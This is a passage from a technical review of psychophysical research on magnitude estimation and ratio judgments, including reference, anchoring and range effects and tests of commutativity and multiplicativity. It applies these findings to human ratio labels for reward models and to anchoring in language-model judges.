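Dividing one report by another does not remove a real change in the exponent. If a judge raises every true ratio to the power one half, the reports for items worth 4, 2 and 0.5 are 2, 1.41 and 0.71. Every ratio between these reports is closer to 1 than the true ratio, whether the items are worth more or less than the reference.

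| Items compared | True ratio | From reports with constant bias | From reports with exponent halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 4 | 2.56 | 2 |
| 4 and 0.5 | 8 | 5.12 | 2.83 |

In a reward model trained on the logarithms of ratios, a constant bias shifts the score gap between items on opposite sides of the reference by a fixed amount, here 0.45 points, and leaves gaps between items on the same side unchanged. A changed exponent multiplies all gaps by the same number.

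If that number were the same for every rater and prompt, it would only change the unit of the scores. But it may vary between prompts if each has its own reference answer. With the loudness exponents of 0.26 and 0.42, equal differences would produce score gaps 1.6 times as large under one reference as under the other. The scores would then lack the common unit that cardinal judgments were supposed to provide, and training would give too much weight to prompts whose reference spread the judgments out more.

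Neither description fits all the data. In Hellman and Zwislocki's experiment, the error grew as tones got further below the reference, so correcting for a single bias on each side of the reference could not remove it. Fagot and Pokorny's tones covered a narrower range, and a constant bias may be a good approximation over moderate distances but fail at extreme ratios.

Bernasconi and Seri use a more general formula,

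ψ(a) / ψ(w) = W(p),

where p is the reported number and W converts it into the ratio the person actually perceives. This separates distortions of the sensation (ψ) from distortions of number (W). Stevens's law is the special case in which ψ is a power function and W leaves numbers unchanged. Otherwise, an exponent fitted to the reports mixes the two functions, and Bernasconi and Seri derive from this why it changes with both the range of the stimuli and the position of the reference. Whether W leaves numbers unchanged is a question for the commutativity and multiplicativity tests.

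### Changing only the number

Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian (1983), in *Consistency of individual exponents in cross-modal matching*, asked whether a person's exponent is a lasting trait. Students assigned numbers to the lengths of lines in two sessions, without a reference. The correlation between their exponents in the two sessions was 0.36 when the sessions were minutes apart, 0.55 after about an hour and 0.35 after a day. After a week it was 0.09, not distinguishable from zero. Exponents were quite reliable within a single session, so measurement error does not explain the drop.

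For loudness, the correlation was still significant after a week. But when the experimenters assigned a different modulus in the second session, the correlation was not significant even with no delay. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian conclude that people are consistent largely because they remember the numbers they used before, and that a new modulus interferes with this memory.

This makes it harder to correct for differences between raters. A developer could estimate how strongly each rater stretches ratios and rescale their judgments, but the estimate might be useless a week later or after a change of modulus. The evidence on how long these differences last is mixed, since another study of loudness found a correlation of 0.59 after eleven weeks. Fagot and Pokorny suggest that modeling the bias would make individual exponents more stable. But they kept the modulus at 100 throughout, so their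 experiment does not test whether the correction works with a different modulus.

### Judging without a reference

Stevens was concerned about these effects, so he dropped the reference and let people choose their own numbers. Fagot and Pokorny could compare the two methods because each of their sessions began with judgments made without a reference. In those judgments, only three of the twelve people departed significantly from the power law for loudness and two for heaviness, whereas all twelve did with a reference and no correction. Dropping the reference is therefore better than using one and ignoring the bias.

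But the free judgments were biased too. For loudness, the average exponent was 0.38 over the three softest tones, 0.35 over the middle three and 0.57 over the loudest three. A tenfold increase in sound pressure would therefore be judged 2.2 times as loud in the middle of the range and 3.7 times as loud at the top. People with high exponents for the softer tones did not tend to have high exponents for the louder ones (the correlation was −0.15). When Fagot and Pokorny used a reference and corrected for bias, exponents for items above and below it correlated at 0.54. Exponents based on three or four tones are imprecise. The free judgments also always came first, when people had less practice, but Fagot and Pokorny checked whether later judgments were better than earlier ones and found no sign that practice explained the difference.

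Range effects also persist without a reference, as do sequence effects, in which a judgment depends on the items before it. Cross (1973) found that loudness judgments depended on earlier ones in the series in an experiment without a reference or modulus.

### The dispute over absolute magnitude estimation

Zwislocki and Goodman proposed absolute magnitude estimation to avoid such effects. They argued that if people already associate numbers with sensations, the experimenter should not ask for ratios. Instead, people match the perceived size of a number to the perceived strength of each stimulus and try to ignore the numbers they gave before. The resulting scale would have a fixed unit as well as a true zero, which would make it stricter than a ratio scale.

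They tested this on 78 people in six series of experiments. In one series, six people heard tones from 6 to 54 decibels above threshold and another six heard tones from 30 to 78. The two groups gave practically the same numbers to the tones they shared. Their numbers should have differed if people spread a favourite set of numbers over whatever range they hear. In another series, twelve children aged five and six judged the lengths of lines. They knew no fractions, yet they used the same numbers as adults wherever they could. For lines that adults gave fractions, the children mostly said 1 instead of raising all their numbers to avoid fractions.

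These are averages, and individuals varied widely. The geometric standard deviation was about 7, so numbers seven times the group's typical value, or one-seventh of it, were not unusual. Averages over about ten people agreed within a factor of about two. Such a shared unit would help to compare groups of raters but would do little to help interpret one rater's number.

Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, tested whether the first items people see affect later judgments. Forty students judged the areas of triangles without a reference item. Those who began with small triangles gave higher numbers than those who began with large ones, even for the same triangles. Reviewers objected that the instructions differed from Zwislocki and Goodman's, so Foley and colleagues ran a second experiment with 20 students and instructions nearly identical to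 Zwislocki and Goodman's.

The result was similar. Students who started with the five smallest triangles gave the five largest an average of 54, while students who saw them in the opposite order gave the largest an average of 14. The averages for the smallest triangles, 1.2 and 0.7, did not differ significantly. The large triangles came out about 46 times as big as the small ones in the first group and 20 times as big in the second. A change of unit alone would have shifted both sets of numbers by the same factor, so the order also changed the ratio, even though nobody had mentioned a reference or a ratio.

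Foley and colleagues suggest that people start near the middle of the numbers they expect to use, to leave room in both directions, and then try to stay consistent. They also found context effects in Zwislocki and Goodman's graphs. Groups whose first tone was 6, 36 or 78 decibels above threshold had exponents of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.43, respectively. In the first session, the exponent was 0.70 to 0.79 for the group that began with the low range and 0.42 to 0.55 for the group that began with the high range. These values are approximate because Foley and colleagues read them off the published graphs. Zwislocki and Goodman had reported no exponents or significance tests.

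In reply to earlier critics, Zwislocki had argued that an absolute scale exists if it appears under even one set of conditions. Foley and colleagues answered that their own conditions hardly differed from the original ones. Unlike Foley and colleagues, Zwislocki and Goodman looked mainly at whether groups give the same number to the same stimulus, and on average they roughly do. But ratio judgments depend on the exponent, which changed with the starting stimulus and the range in both sets of experiments.

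Foley and colleagues still advise against a reference with an assigned number. Fagot and Pokorny's data support this advice if the researcher takes the reports at face value. Without a reference, however, the items a person judged earlier have a similar influence, which is harder to account for unless everyone sees the same items in the same order. With a fixed reference, the researcher at least knows what people compared each item with.

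The ratio-of-ratios condition can also be checked without physical measurements, because it involves only the raters' reports. Answers from an AI system have no physical measure like sound pressure, so judgments of their quality can't be fitted with a power law. But raters could judge the same two answers against several reference answers, all worse than both. If the quotient of the two reports stays the same across references, a constant bias may explain any other effect of the reference, and the ratio between the two answers is still usable. If the quotient changes by more than the raters' ordinary inconsistency, the reference has altered the ratio as well.

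## Reference effects when people and language models judge text

### Dialogue replies scored against a human reply

In the RankME experiments, crowd workers agreed with each other more when they scored texts against a reference sentence with a preset number than when they used a six-point scale. The reference may have helped them judge quality, or it may only have given everyone the same starting number. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared two ways of setting the number.

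Crowd workers judged three dialogue systems' replies to 50 Reddit conversations for readability and for coherence, meaning how well a reply fits the conversation. Each worker used one of four methods, with 40 workers per method. Two were forms of magnitude estimation, in which workers scored each reply relative to the one a Reddit user had written. In one version, the human reply was always worth 100. In the other, the researchers calculated its value automatically for each conversation, using counts of syllables, words and sentences for readability and similarity of meaning for coherence. The other two methods were a six-point scale and a ranking of the three replies.

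| Method | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Reference value calculated | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Reference fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

(Agreement is an intraclass correlation. Santhanam and Shaikh mark the 0.95 as not statistically significant, which is odd for such a high value.)

If workers had scored in proportion to the reference, changing its value would have rescaled everyone's numbers equally and left agreement as high as before. The lower agreement suggests that some workers did not. The calculated values may also have seemed wrong to them, since the same formulas, applied to the systems' replies, gave values that correlated slightly negatively with the workers' own ratings. Hellman and Zwislocki's listeners had similar difficulty when the reference number did not suit the tone's loudness.

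Santhanam and Shaikh did not report average ratings, so their results don't show whether the reference number raised or lowered ratings. When workers used a reference, their readability and coherence ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the fixed value and 0.77 with calculated values, compared with only 0.1 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the reference number pulled both ratings towards it. But the calculated values were different for readability and coherence, so a shared value of 100 can't fully explain the correlations. Another possible explanation is that workers could choose any number from 0 to 999, and those who liked large numbers may have used them for both criteria.

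A second experiment, in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), tested whether a reference changes the ratings. In it, 77 crowd workers judged replies by magnitude estimation. Forty-one saw the human reply and its value of 100, and the other 36 saw neither. About half of each group rated readability and coherence on the same screen, and the rest rated them on separate screens.

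| | No reference | Reference at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| Average rating, separate screens | 61.3 | 69.0 |
| Agreement on readability, one screen | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on coherence, one screen | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Agreement on readability, separate screens | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on coherence, separate screens | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The reference therefore moved the ratings towards 100 and raised agreement between workers in three of the four comparisons. The human reply and the number always appeared together, so the experiment cannot show which caused these changes. The number seems more likely, because a good human reply should, if anything, have made the systems' replies look worse.

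The effect on the average ratings depended on a few people. Among workers who used one screen and finished faster than average, the average rating was 71.2 without a reference and 73.5 with one. Among slower workers, it was 39.7 without a reference (from only seven people) and 72.4 with one. (One published table swaps the sizes of the fast and slow groups, but the overall average of 58.9 requires eleven fast workers and seven slow ones.) The pattern was similar on separate screens, where the reference changed the average by 2 points among fast workers and 24 points among nine slow ones. Perhaps people who take longer pay more attention to the reference, but the groups are too small to tell.

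### What higher agreement can hide

Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that the higher agreement may itself result from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. Suppose that, without a reference, one rater gives two replies 20 and 40 and another gives them 60 and 120. They disagree about every number, but both consider the second reply twice as good. A reference worth 100 might lead both raters to say 50 and 100. They now agree perfectly, and the ratio is still 2. If the reference pulls both raters further, to 80 and 100, they still agree perfectly, but the ratio has dropped to 1.25.

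A rise in average ratings could come from a change of unit or from compressed ratios. Researchers would need to compare the ratios between particular replies with and without the reference to tell which, but Santhanam and colleagues report only averages over all replies.

### Judging importance from the top, the bottom or both

Decision analysis, where people judge how important different criteria are to a decision, provides clearer evidence of changed ratios. Importance, like the quality of an answer, has no physical measure. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, asked 146 university students in Tehran to weigh cost, time, environmental impact and comfort when choosing between buses, taxis and the metro. Each student used three methods in random order.

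In SMART (the simple multi-attribute rating technique), the student gives the least important criterion 10 points and the others more. In Swing, the student imagines an option that is as bad as possible on every criterion, gives 100 points to the criterion they would most like to improve, and gives the others 100 or fewer. In both methods, dividing each score by the total gives weights that add up to 1.

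In the best-worst method, the student rates, on a scale from 1 to 9, how much more important the top criterion is than each of the others, and how much more important each criterion is than the bottom one. A program then finds the weights that fit both sets of judgments most closely.

If students reported true ratios, all three methods would give the same weights. These are the averages for the 84 students who named the same most and least important criteria every time:

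| Criterion | Swing | SMART | Best-worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.367 | 0.425 | 0.555 |
| Second | 0.292 | 0.304 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.222 | 0.207 | 0.144 |
| Least important | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

The average weight of the most important criterion was 3.1 times that of the least important with Swing, 6.5 times with SMART and 9.1 times with the best-worst method. A change of unit cannot explain these differences, because dividing the weights by their total removes the unit.

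Rezaei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one person scored the same three criteria twice. Starting from the most important criterion, the person gave them 100, 90 and 70 points. Starting from the least important, the person gave them 40, 20 and 10. The gap between the most and least important criteria was 30 points both times, but the ratio was 1.4 in the first case and 4 in the second. This is what we would expect if the person judged differences rather than ratios, but a single case cannot establish that.

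The true weights are unknown, so it is hard to say which method is most accurate. Rezaei and colleagues favour the best-worst method because it spreads the weights furthest apart. They argue that the weights become too similar when people stay too close to a single starting number, and they cite an earlier experiment with known correct values in which both SMART and Swing had this effect. But a method could also spread the weights too far. The average ratio of 9.1 is close to 9, the highest number on the best-worst scale, so the scale may have influenced the result. The questions also differ, since Swing questions are about improving a criterion from its worst level to its best, while SMART questions are only about importance.

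Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) used no starting numbers in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. In the Tradeoff procedure, a person looks for two options that are equally good, for example by deciding how much extra rent would cancel out the benefit of a shorter commute. The analyst calculates the attribute weights from several such pairs that all share a reference attribute. In the experiment, 336 participants considered three attributes of an apartment. The experiment varied whether the reference was the most important attribute, the least important one or both.

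Sun and colleagues predicted that using the most important attribute as the reference would raise the weights of the most and least important attributes and lower the weight of the one in between. They expected using the least important attribute to do the opposite, and using both to cancel some of the error. They found that the reference had a significant effect and that using both attributes reduced this effect. A reference item can therefore change people's relative weights even when it has no number attached. Because the true weights are again unknown, the results show that using both attributes improved consistency, but not whether it improved accuracy.

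A similar precaution for AI answers would be to have raters compare each answer with both a poor reference answer and an excellent one. Like the second reference in Fagot and Pokorny's bias correction, the extra comparison could reveal an error that a single reference hides. But none of these experiments varied the reference answer while collecting human ratio judgments for a reward model. The dialogue experiments changed the reference's number or removed the reference, but never replaced the human reply with a better or worse one. The weighting experiments changed the reference item, but people judged criteria, not answers. The size of the effect on judgments of AI answers is therefore unknown.

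### Choosing a reference model for a benchmark

Researchers have varied the reference answer in large-scale studies of language-model judges. These models score or compare answers in place of human raters, including to label training data. Because comparing every pair of systems is expensive, benchmarks such as Arena-Hard compare each system with a single reference model. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of reference matters.

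They took the answers of 22 models to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard and had five language-model judges compare every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, they ranked the models using all the comparisons, then ranked them again using only the comparisons with one reference model. They repeated the second ranking with each of the 22 models as the reference and measured its agreement with the full ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

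With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a correlation of 0.96. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, with a correlation of 0.82. Weak models also tended to be poor references, but o3 was the worst for all five judges. On a second benchmark with 11 models, the worst reference was Falcon 40B, a weak model, with a correlation of 0.60.

Agreement with human preferences shows a similar pattern, although the published figures conflict. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the table of all 22 references gives correlations with this ranking from 0.32 to 0.58, a gap of 0.26, but the text and a summary table give a gap of 0.19. Across the five judges, the gaps range from 0.16 to 0.30 in the full tables and from 0.18 to 0.31 in the summary. The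 full tables again put o3 last for every judge, so the main finding holds whichever figures are right. The average reference did almost as well as all pairs together. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, its correlation with the human ranking was 0.48, compared with 0.50 for all pairs.

An extreme reference is poor for ranking other models because it wins or loses nearly every comparison. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so counting wins on those prompts does not help rank the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if their verdicts against the reference differ. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative reference.

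The Bradley-Terry model gives a way to estimate this loss. If p is the probability that the reference wins, the information that one comparison provides about the score gap is

p (1 − p).

This is 0.25 when the reference and the other model are evenly matched, but 0.0475 when the reference wins 95% of the time. Estimating the gap with the same precision takes about five times as many comparisons in the second case.

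The poor results with o3 as the reference come from information lost in choices, so they are not evidence that a strong reference distorts reported ratios. A judge who always prefers o3 may be right every time, but those choices don't show how far behind the other models are. If the same judge could accurately report that o3's answer was twice as good as one model's and ten times as good as another's, those ratios would separate the two models even with an extreme reference.

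Collecting more choices should reduce the loss, but even when Don-Yehiya and colleagues used all 750 prompts, the ranking with o3 as the reference agreed with the human ranking much less than the others did. Either 750 prompts are too few or some of the error has another cause, such as judges with intransitive preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55% win rate between two models would take about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the reference and about 1,010 with the most informative reference.

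Their judges also graded each win as slight or clear. For an average reference, a statistical test that used only wins and losses needed 1,143 prompts to detect a small difference, while one that also used the grades needed 930. Grades can therefore recover some of the information about strength that a choice leaves out, if the second test's stronger assumptions hold.

The best reference depends on what the judge reports. For choices, it should be about as good as the answers being compared. For ratio judgments with a constant bias, it should be either better than all the answers or worse than all of them, so that the bias cancels. But a reference too far from the answers in quality may reintroduce the distortions that Hellman and Zwislocki found for very soft tones.

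### Earlier scores and language-model judges

Language-model judges can also anchor on numbers. In many applications, a judge scores a text, another model revises it, and the judge's next prompt contains the earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tests whether that score affects the new one. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. They either received no information about earlier attempts or were told that the text was a revision and given an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4, the threshold for accepting a text.

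The added information lowered the average score given by seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B, while Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate also fell by 22 percentage points.

It is less clear that the number itself caused the drop. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but the probability of each score was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, however, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27. GPT-4.1 was not told that the prior score was random, so a judge that treats an earlier low score as a sign of hidden faults is not necessarily making a mistake, though its score is no longer independent evidence.

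For a reward model, it matters whether such a shift is the same for every answer to a prompt. An equal shift would change the ratios between scores but not the differences. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only one answer per task, so their main experiment cannot show whether competing answers shift equally. The average shift did vary by type of task, from 0.05 points for code review to 0.34 for factual questions.

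Warning the judge to ignore the earlier score had mixed results. On the one summary Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 points without the warning, 0.46 with it and 0.63 when the prompt required step-by-step analysis. The warning did help in a separate test, where GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories. A wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is more reliable.

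Newer models may be more resistant to anchoring, but the evidence comes from estimating facts, not judging text. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) found anchoring on 22% to 61% of questions, depending on the model, and the two reasoning models tested were the least affected. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) measured anchoring on an index where 0 means that an irrelevant number has no influence and 1 means that the estimate moves by the same proportion as the number. The index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but low for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, screening showed that GPT-6.1 Sol knew many of the answers, and a model that already knows a fact has no reason to rely on an irrelevant number. A model judging an essay cannot recall its quality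 from memory in the same way.

A correction that works for one judge can make another worse. Asking for five weighted estimates, rather than one, lowered Jhang's index to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

Some developers give the judge a reference to make its scores more consistent. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that changing the reference answer shifts the scores, and recommends using a reference answer that deserves full marks. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) instead showed the judge, GPT-5.4, a scored answer to a different prompt. They then had it score four answers to the current prompt from 1 to 10 and counted how often the correct answer got the highest score.

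Accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% with a good one and 73.8% with a bad one. These differences are small compared with the margin of error of about two points. Lail and Markham, who work for a company that sells AI evaluation, then averaged eight scores per answer. This raised accuracy to 81.5%, and adding an example changed it by no more than 0.2 points. The example may have reduced random variation that averaging removes anyway. Accuracy in this test depends only on which answer scores highest, so the example could have changed the gaps between scores without changing accuracy.

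## Whether people's ratio numbers behave like ratios

Bernasconi and Seri's formula includes a function W, which converts the number a person reports into the ratio they perceive. Researchers who take ratio judgments at face value assume W changes nothing, so "three times" means a perceived ratio of 3. The mathematical psychologist Louis Narens worked out how to test this assumption in 1996 and restated the analysis in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture* (2006).

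### Commutativity and multiplicativity

The tests usually rely on ratio production, which is magnitude estimation in reverse. The experimenter names a number, and the person adjusts a stimulus until it seems that many times as strong as a reference. Let f_p(t) be the stimulus that a person produces when asked for something p times as strong as t. Commutativity requires, for example, that

f_2(f_3(t)) = f_3(f_2(t)),

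so tripling and then doubling ends at the same stimulus as doubling and then tripling. Multiplicativity requires that

f_2(f_3(t)) = f_6(t).

Some ways of making ratio judgments violate commutativity. If someone doubles by multiplying by 2 but "triples" by adding 10, then starting from 10, doubling first gives 30 and tripling first gives 40.

Narens proves that if the order of the instructions never matters, and some technical conditions hold (such as a larger number always producing a stronger stimulus), the stimuli have a ratio scale on which each instruction multiplies by a constant. "Twice" multiplies by c_2 and "three times" by c_3, but these need not be 2 and 3. If multiplicativity also holds, there is a scale on which they are 2 and 3, and researchers can treat the spoken numbers as ratios on that scale.

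Some distortions pass both tests. Suppose people say "p times" whenever they perceive a ratio of p squared. Then "twice" means 4 and "three times" means 9, and their product is 36, which is what "six times" means. Taking the square root of every scale value makes the spoken numbers correct. In a reward model trained on the logarithms of the spoken ratios, this distortion would only halve every score gap, which is a change of unit. Multiplicativity therefore fails only when a distortion does more than change the unit.

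### Doubling, tripling and six times as loud

Ellermeier and Faulhammer published the first test of both conditions in 2000. Ten people, including the two researchers, made a 1,000-hertz tone two, three, five, six or seven times as loud as a reference, in most cases using references of 40 and 55 decibels. They also tripled the loudness of the tones they had doubled and doubled the loudness of the tones they had tripled. Each person made 15 adjustments of each kind, in random order.

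Commutativity, which means that two ratio adjustments give the same result in either order, held in 17 of 19 tests, each on one person at one starting level. Multiplicativity, which means that the two adjustments give the same result as a single adjustment by their product, failed in 16 of those 17. For one typical listener, doubling and then tripling the loudness, or the reverse, led to 86.5 and 86.9 decibels, but making the sound "six times as loud" led to only 81.9.

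The average gap was about 5 decibels, roughly five times the smallest difference people can hear. Doubling and tripling even overshot "seven times as loud" by 3.5 to 4 decibels. Ellermeier and Faulhammer extrapolated that the two steps together were equivalent to about "nine times as loud", though Narens puts the figure at about twelve.

An error made at every step would count twice in a two-step sequence. As a check, two listeners first matched the reference tone and later made the matched tone six times as loud, so that this sequence also had two steps. The discrepancy remained, but matching two tones may not involve the same error as making one louder.

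If people always produced 1.5 times the ratio they were asked for, except when asked to make two tones equally loud, "six times" would produce a ratio of 9, while "twice" followed by "three times" would produce 3 × 4.5 = 13.5. Fagot and Pokorny modelled this kind of constant bias. Ellermeier and Faulhammer noted that a factor of 1.5 roughly fits their data, but rejected it because it would also apply to "one times as loud", which should leave the tone unchanged. A factor that applies only to unequal tones avoids this objection. Comparing "two times, then six times" with "three times, then four times" would test the idea, since both sequences have two steps and should therefore be biased equally, but the result would have been too loud for most listeners.

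If the bias is constant, judging every answer against one worse reference answer would cancel it. Otherwise, researchers would have to estimate what each spoken number stands for.

Other experiments have produced the same combination of results. Narens reports that Zimmer found it when people made tones a half, a third and a sixth as loud. *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions* (Ellermeier and Kattner, 2026) lists further studies of brightness, circle size, tone duration and pitch intervals. Kattner and Ellermeier (2014) tested pitch intervals on musicians and non-musicians in *Fractionation of pitch intervals*.

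### From sound to light and back

Ellermeier and Kattner also tested whether commutativity holds when people switch between senses. Thirteen people, including Ellermeier, adjusted the loudness of noise bursts and the brightness of grey squares on a screen. Some sequences stayed within one sense. In others, participants had to make a sound, for example, twice as loud as a square was bright, and later make a square three times as bright as that sound was loud.

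| Sequence | Order made a significant difference | Evidence for commutativity stronger than 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Within one sense | 2 of 26 tests | 10 of 26 tests |
| Across senses and back | 9 of 26 tests | 6 of 26 tests |

At a significance level of 0.1, two or three of 26 tests would show a difference by chance, so the first row contains no sign of a violation. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The Bayesian analysis in the last column compares how well commutativity and its violation each explain the data. By that analysis, most tests were inconclusive, even within one sense.

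The result also depended on whether people adjusted loudness directly or went through brightness. When they doubled and then tripled a sound's loudness directly, the final sound was 3.6 decibels more intense on average than when they went through brightness. When they tripled first, the difference was 5.7 decibels. If "twice" and "three times" had the same meaning on a single internal scale, both routes should have given the same result.

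Ellermeier and Kattner explain this by internal reference points. To make a sound three times as loud as a light is bright, a person needs one starting level for judging loudness and another for judging brightness. The order of the steps matters if the starting level for loudness depends on whether the sound is the standard or the stimulus being adjusted. If the starting levels differ between tasks within one sense and tasks across senses, the final stimuli will differ too, even when order doesn't matter.

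Heller reanalyzed an earlier experiment with 20 people and found that the estimated starting level was higher on the adjusted scale for all but one of them. But Heller estimated these levels from the same judgments they were meant to explain. Ellermeier and Kattner acknowledge that their account is post hoc and that context effects could also explain the results. They suggest trying to shift the reference points directly, for example by changing the background light or noise.

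When raters compare two answers to the same prompt, the task is more like comparing stimuli within one sense than across senses. But a reward model also needs "twice as good" to mean the same thing for code as for poetry, and the results across senses are a reason to check whether it does.

### Ratios or fixed amounts

Commutativity shows that each number word has a constant effect, but the effect need not be multiplication. Suppose "twice" adds 3 units of loudness and "three times" adds 5. Applying them in either order adds 8 units, so commutativity holds. If "six times" adds 7 units instead of 8, multiplicativity fails in the same direction as in Ellermeier and Faulhammer's data. Someone who never perceives a ratio could therefore produce both of their results.

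This is compatible with Narens's theorem. Adding 3 to a value x multiplies exp(x) by exp(3), so the exponential function can turn any scale on which the instructions add fixed amounts into a ratio scale. Under the theorem, a ratio scale can represent the judgments, but people need not perceive ratios.

Narens describes an experiment by Ellermeier, Narens and Dielmann that combined ratio and difference instructions. People made a tone two or three times as loud and also increased its loudness by the difference between two other tones. With true ratios and differences, the order of these steps should matter. For example, tripling 10 and then adding 5 gives 35, while adding 5 and then tripling gives 45. But order had no significant effect for four of the six people, as if they had treated both instructions as the same kind of operation.

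### One operation for two instructions

The psychologist Torgerson had suggested this in 1961, and an experiment by Garner was part of the main evidence. Garner asked 18 people to set a tone between two others, once so that the two differences in loudness were equal and once so that the two ratios were equal. If the outer tones had loudnesses of 1 and 9, the first instruction should lead to 5 and the second to 3. Thirteen people chose the same tone both times. Torgerson concluded that people perceive only one quantitative relation between two stimuli, and that experiments could not show whether it was a ratio or a difference.

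Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, argues that people judge differences whether they are asked for ratios or differences. The first step is to show that people use the same relation for both instructions, which requires pairs of stimuli that ratios and differences rank differently. For example, 4 and 1 have a larger ratio than 7 and 3 but a smaller difference. Someone who could judge both relations would rank these pairs in opposite orders under the two instructions.

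Birnbaum reanalysed nine experiments that asked for both kinds of judgment. They covered heaviness, loudness, pitch in two ranges, the darkness of dot patterns and grey papers, the likableness of adjectives, and how far east or west American cities lie. In each experiment, the two instructions led to nearly the same ranking of pairs. The ratio judgments were roughly an exponential function of subjective differences:

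R = exp(b (s_A − s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the subjective values of the two items and b depends on the procedure.

The rival theory was that people do judge ratios but exaggerate them when they report numbers. Earlier work by Rule and Curtis implied that people raise the ratios they perceive to a power of about 1.47, so a perceived ratio of about 3.8 is reported as 7. With this power, the rival theory fit worse than subtraction in all nine experiments. Raising the power to 3 made it fit better than subtraction in one experiment, on likableness. The two theories make nearly the same predictions at such high powers, so this is weak evidence that people judge ratios. Still, likableness is probably the closest of the nine topics to the quality of an answer.

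Birnbaum acknowledges that no experiment can rule out a very small difference between the two kinds of judgment. Narens notes that some people sometimes distinguish ratios from differences.

The experiments with cities show how subtraction can produce numbers that look like ratios. The question "How many times as far east is Philadelphia as San Francisco?" has no correct answer, because easterliness has no zero. People still answered such questions, and their answers fit a ratio model well.

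Birnbaum attributes this to the examples in the instructions, where 100 meant equal, 800 meant eight times as far east and 12.5 meant one-eighth as far. A person could assign 12.5 to the largest westward distance, 100 to no distance and 800 to the same distance eastward. The three distances are equally spaced, but each number is eight times the one before. A good fit to a ratio model therefore does not prove that people perceive ratios, and neither does a good score on a consistency index based on multiplicativity.

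People seem to judge ratios when they compare differences. It makes sense to ask how many times as far it is from San Francisco to Philadelphia as from San Francisco to Denver, because a distance has a true zero. Birnbaum cites several experiments in which people used both ratios and subtraction to answer such questions. The results fit best if the differences come from subtraction, so Birnbaum rejects Torgerson's view that nobody can identify the basic relation.

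### Ratio reports as training labels

If Birnbaum's formula is right, taking the logarithm of a ratio report recovers a difference:

ln R = b (s_A − s_B).

Adding the same amount to every s leaves the reports unchanged, and so does doubling every s while halving b. The logarithms of the reports therefore determine the values only on an interval scale. Bradley-Terry scores also have an arbitrary zero, but their unit is fixed. If the values behind the two kinds of judgment are the same, one constant is enough to convert between the two scales.

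Choices could provide that constant. Suppose raters say that one answer is twice as good as another, and in repeated choices the better answer wins with odds of 3 to 1. The score gap is then ln 3 (1.10) instead of ln 2 (0.69), so the constant is 1.58. Pairs that raters call "four times as good" should have a score gap of 1.58 × ln 4 (2.20), which means odds of 9 to 1. If the observed odds were very different, the conversion would be wrong.

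Whitfill and Slocum's result about constants added to each prompt's scores means that training doesn't need a true zero. This may be an advantage, because raters could use "twice as good" to mean a gap of a certain size even when one answer is worse than no answer.

The unit is a bigger concern. Birnbaum cites an experiment by Veit in which people judged the same grey papers after seeing different example ratios. The largest average "ratio" was 5.3 when the examples went up to 4 and 7.4 when they went up to 8, a difference of about a fifth on a logarithmic scale. Giving every rater the same examples would remove this source of variation, but raters might still adjust their numbers to each prompt. If they say "eight times as good" for the largest gap on each prompt, correcting a spelling mistake could get the same label as correcting a dangerous medical error.

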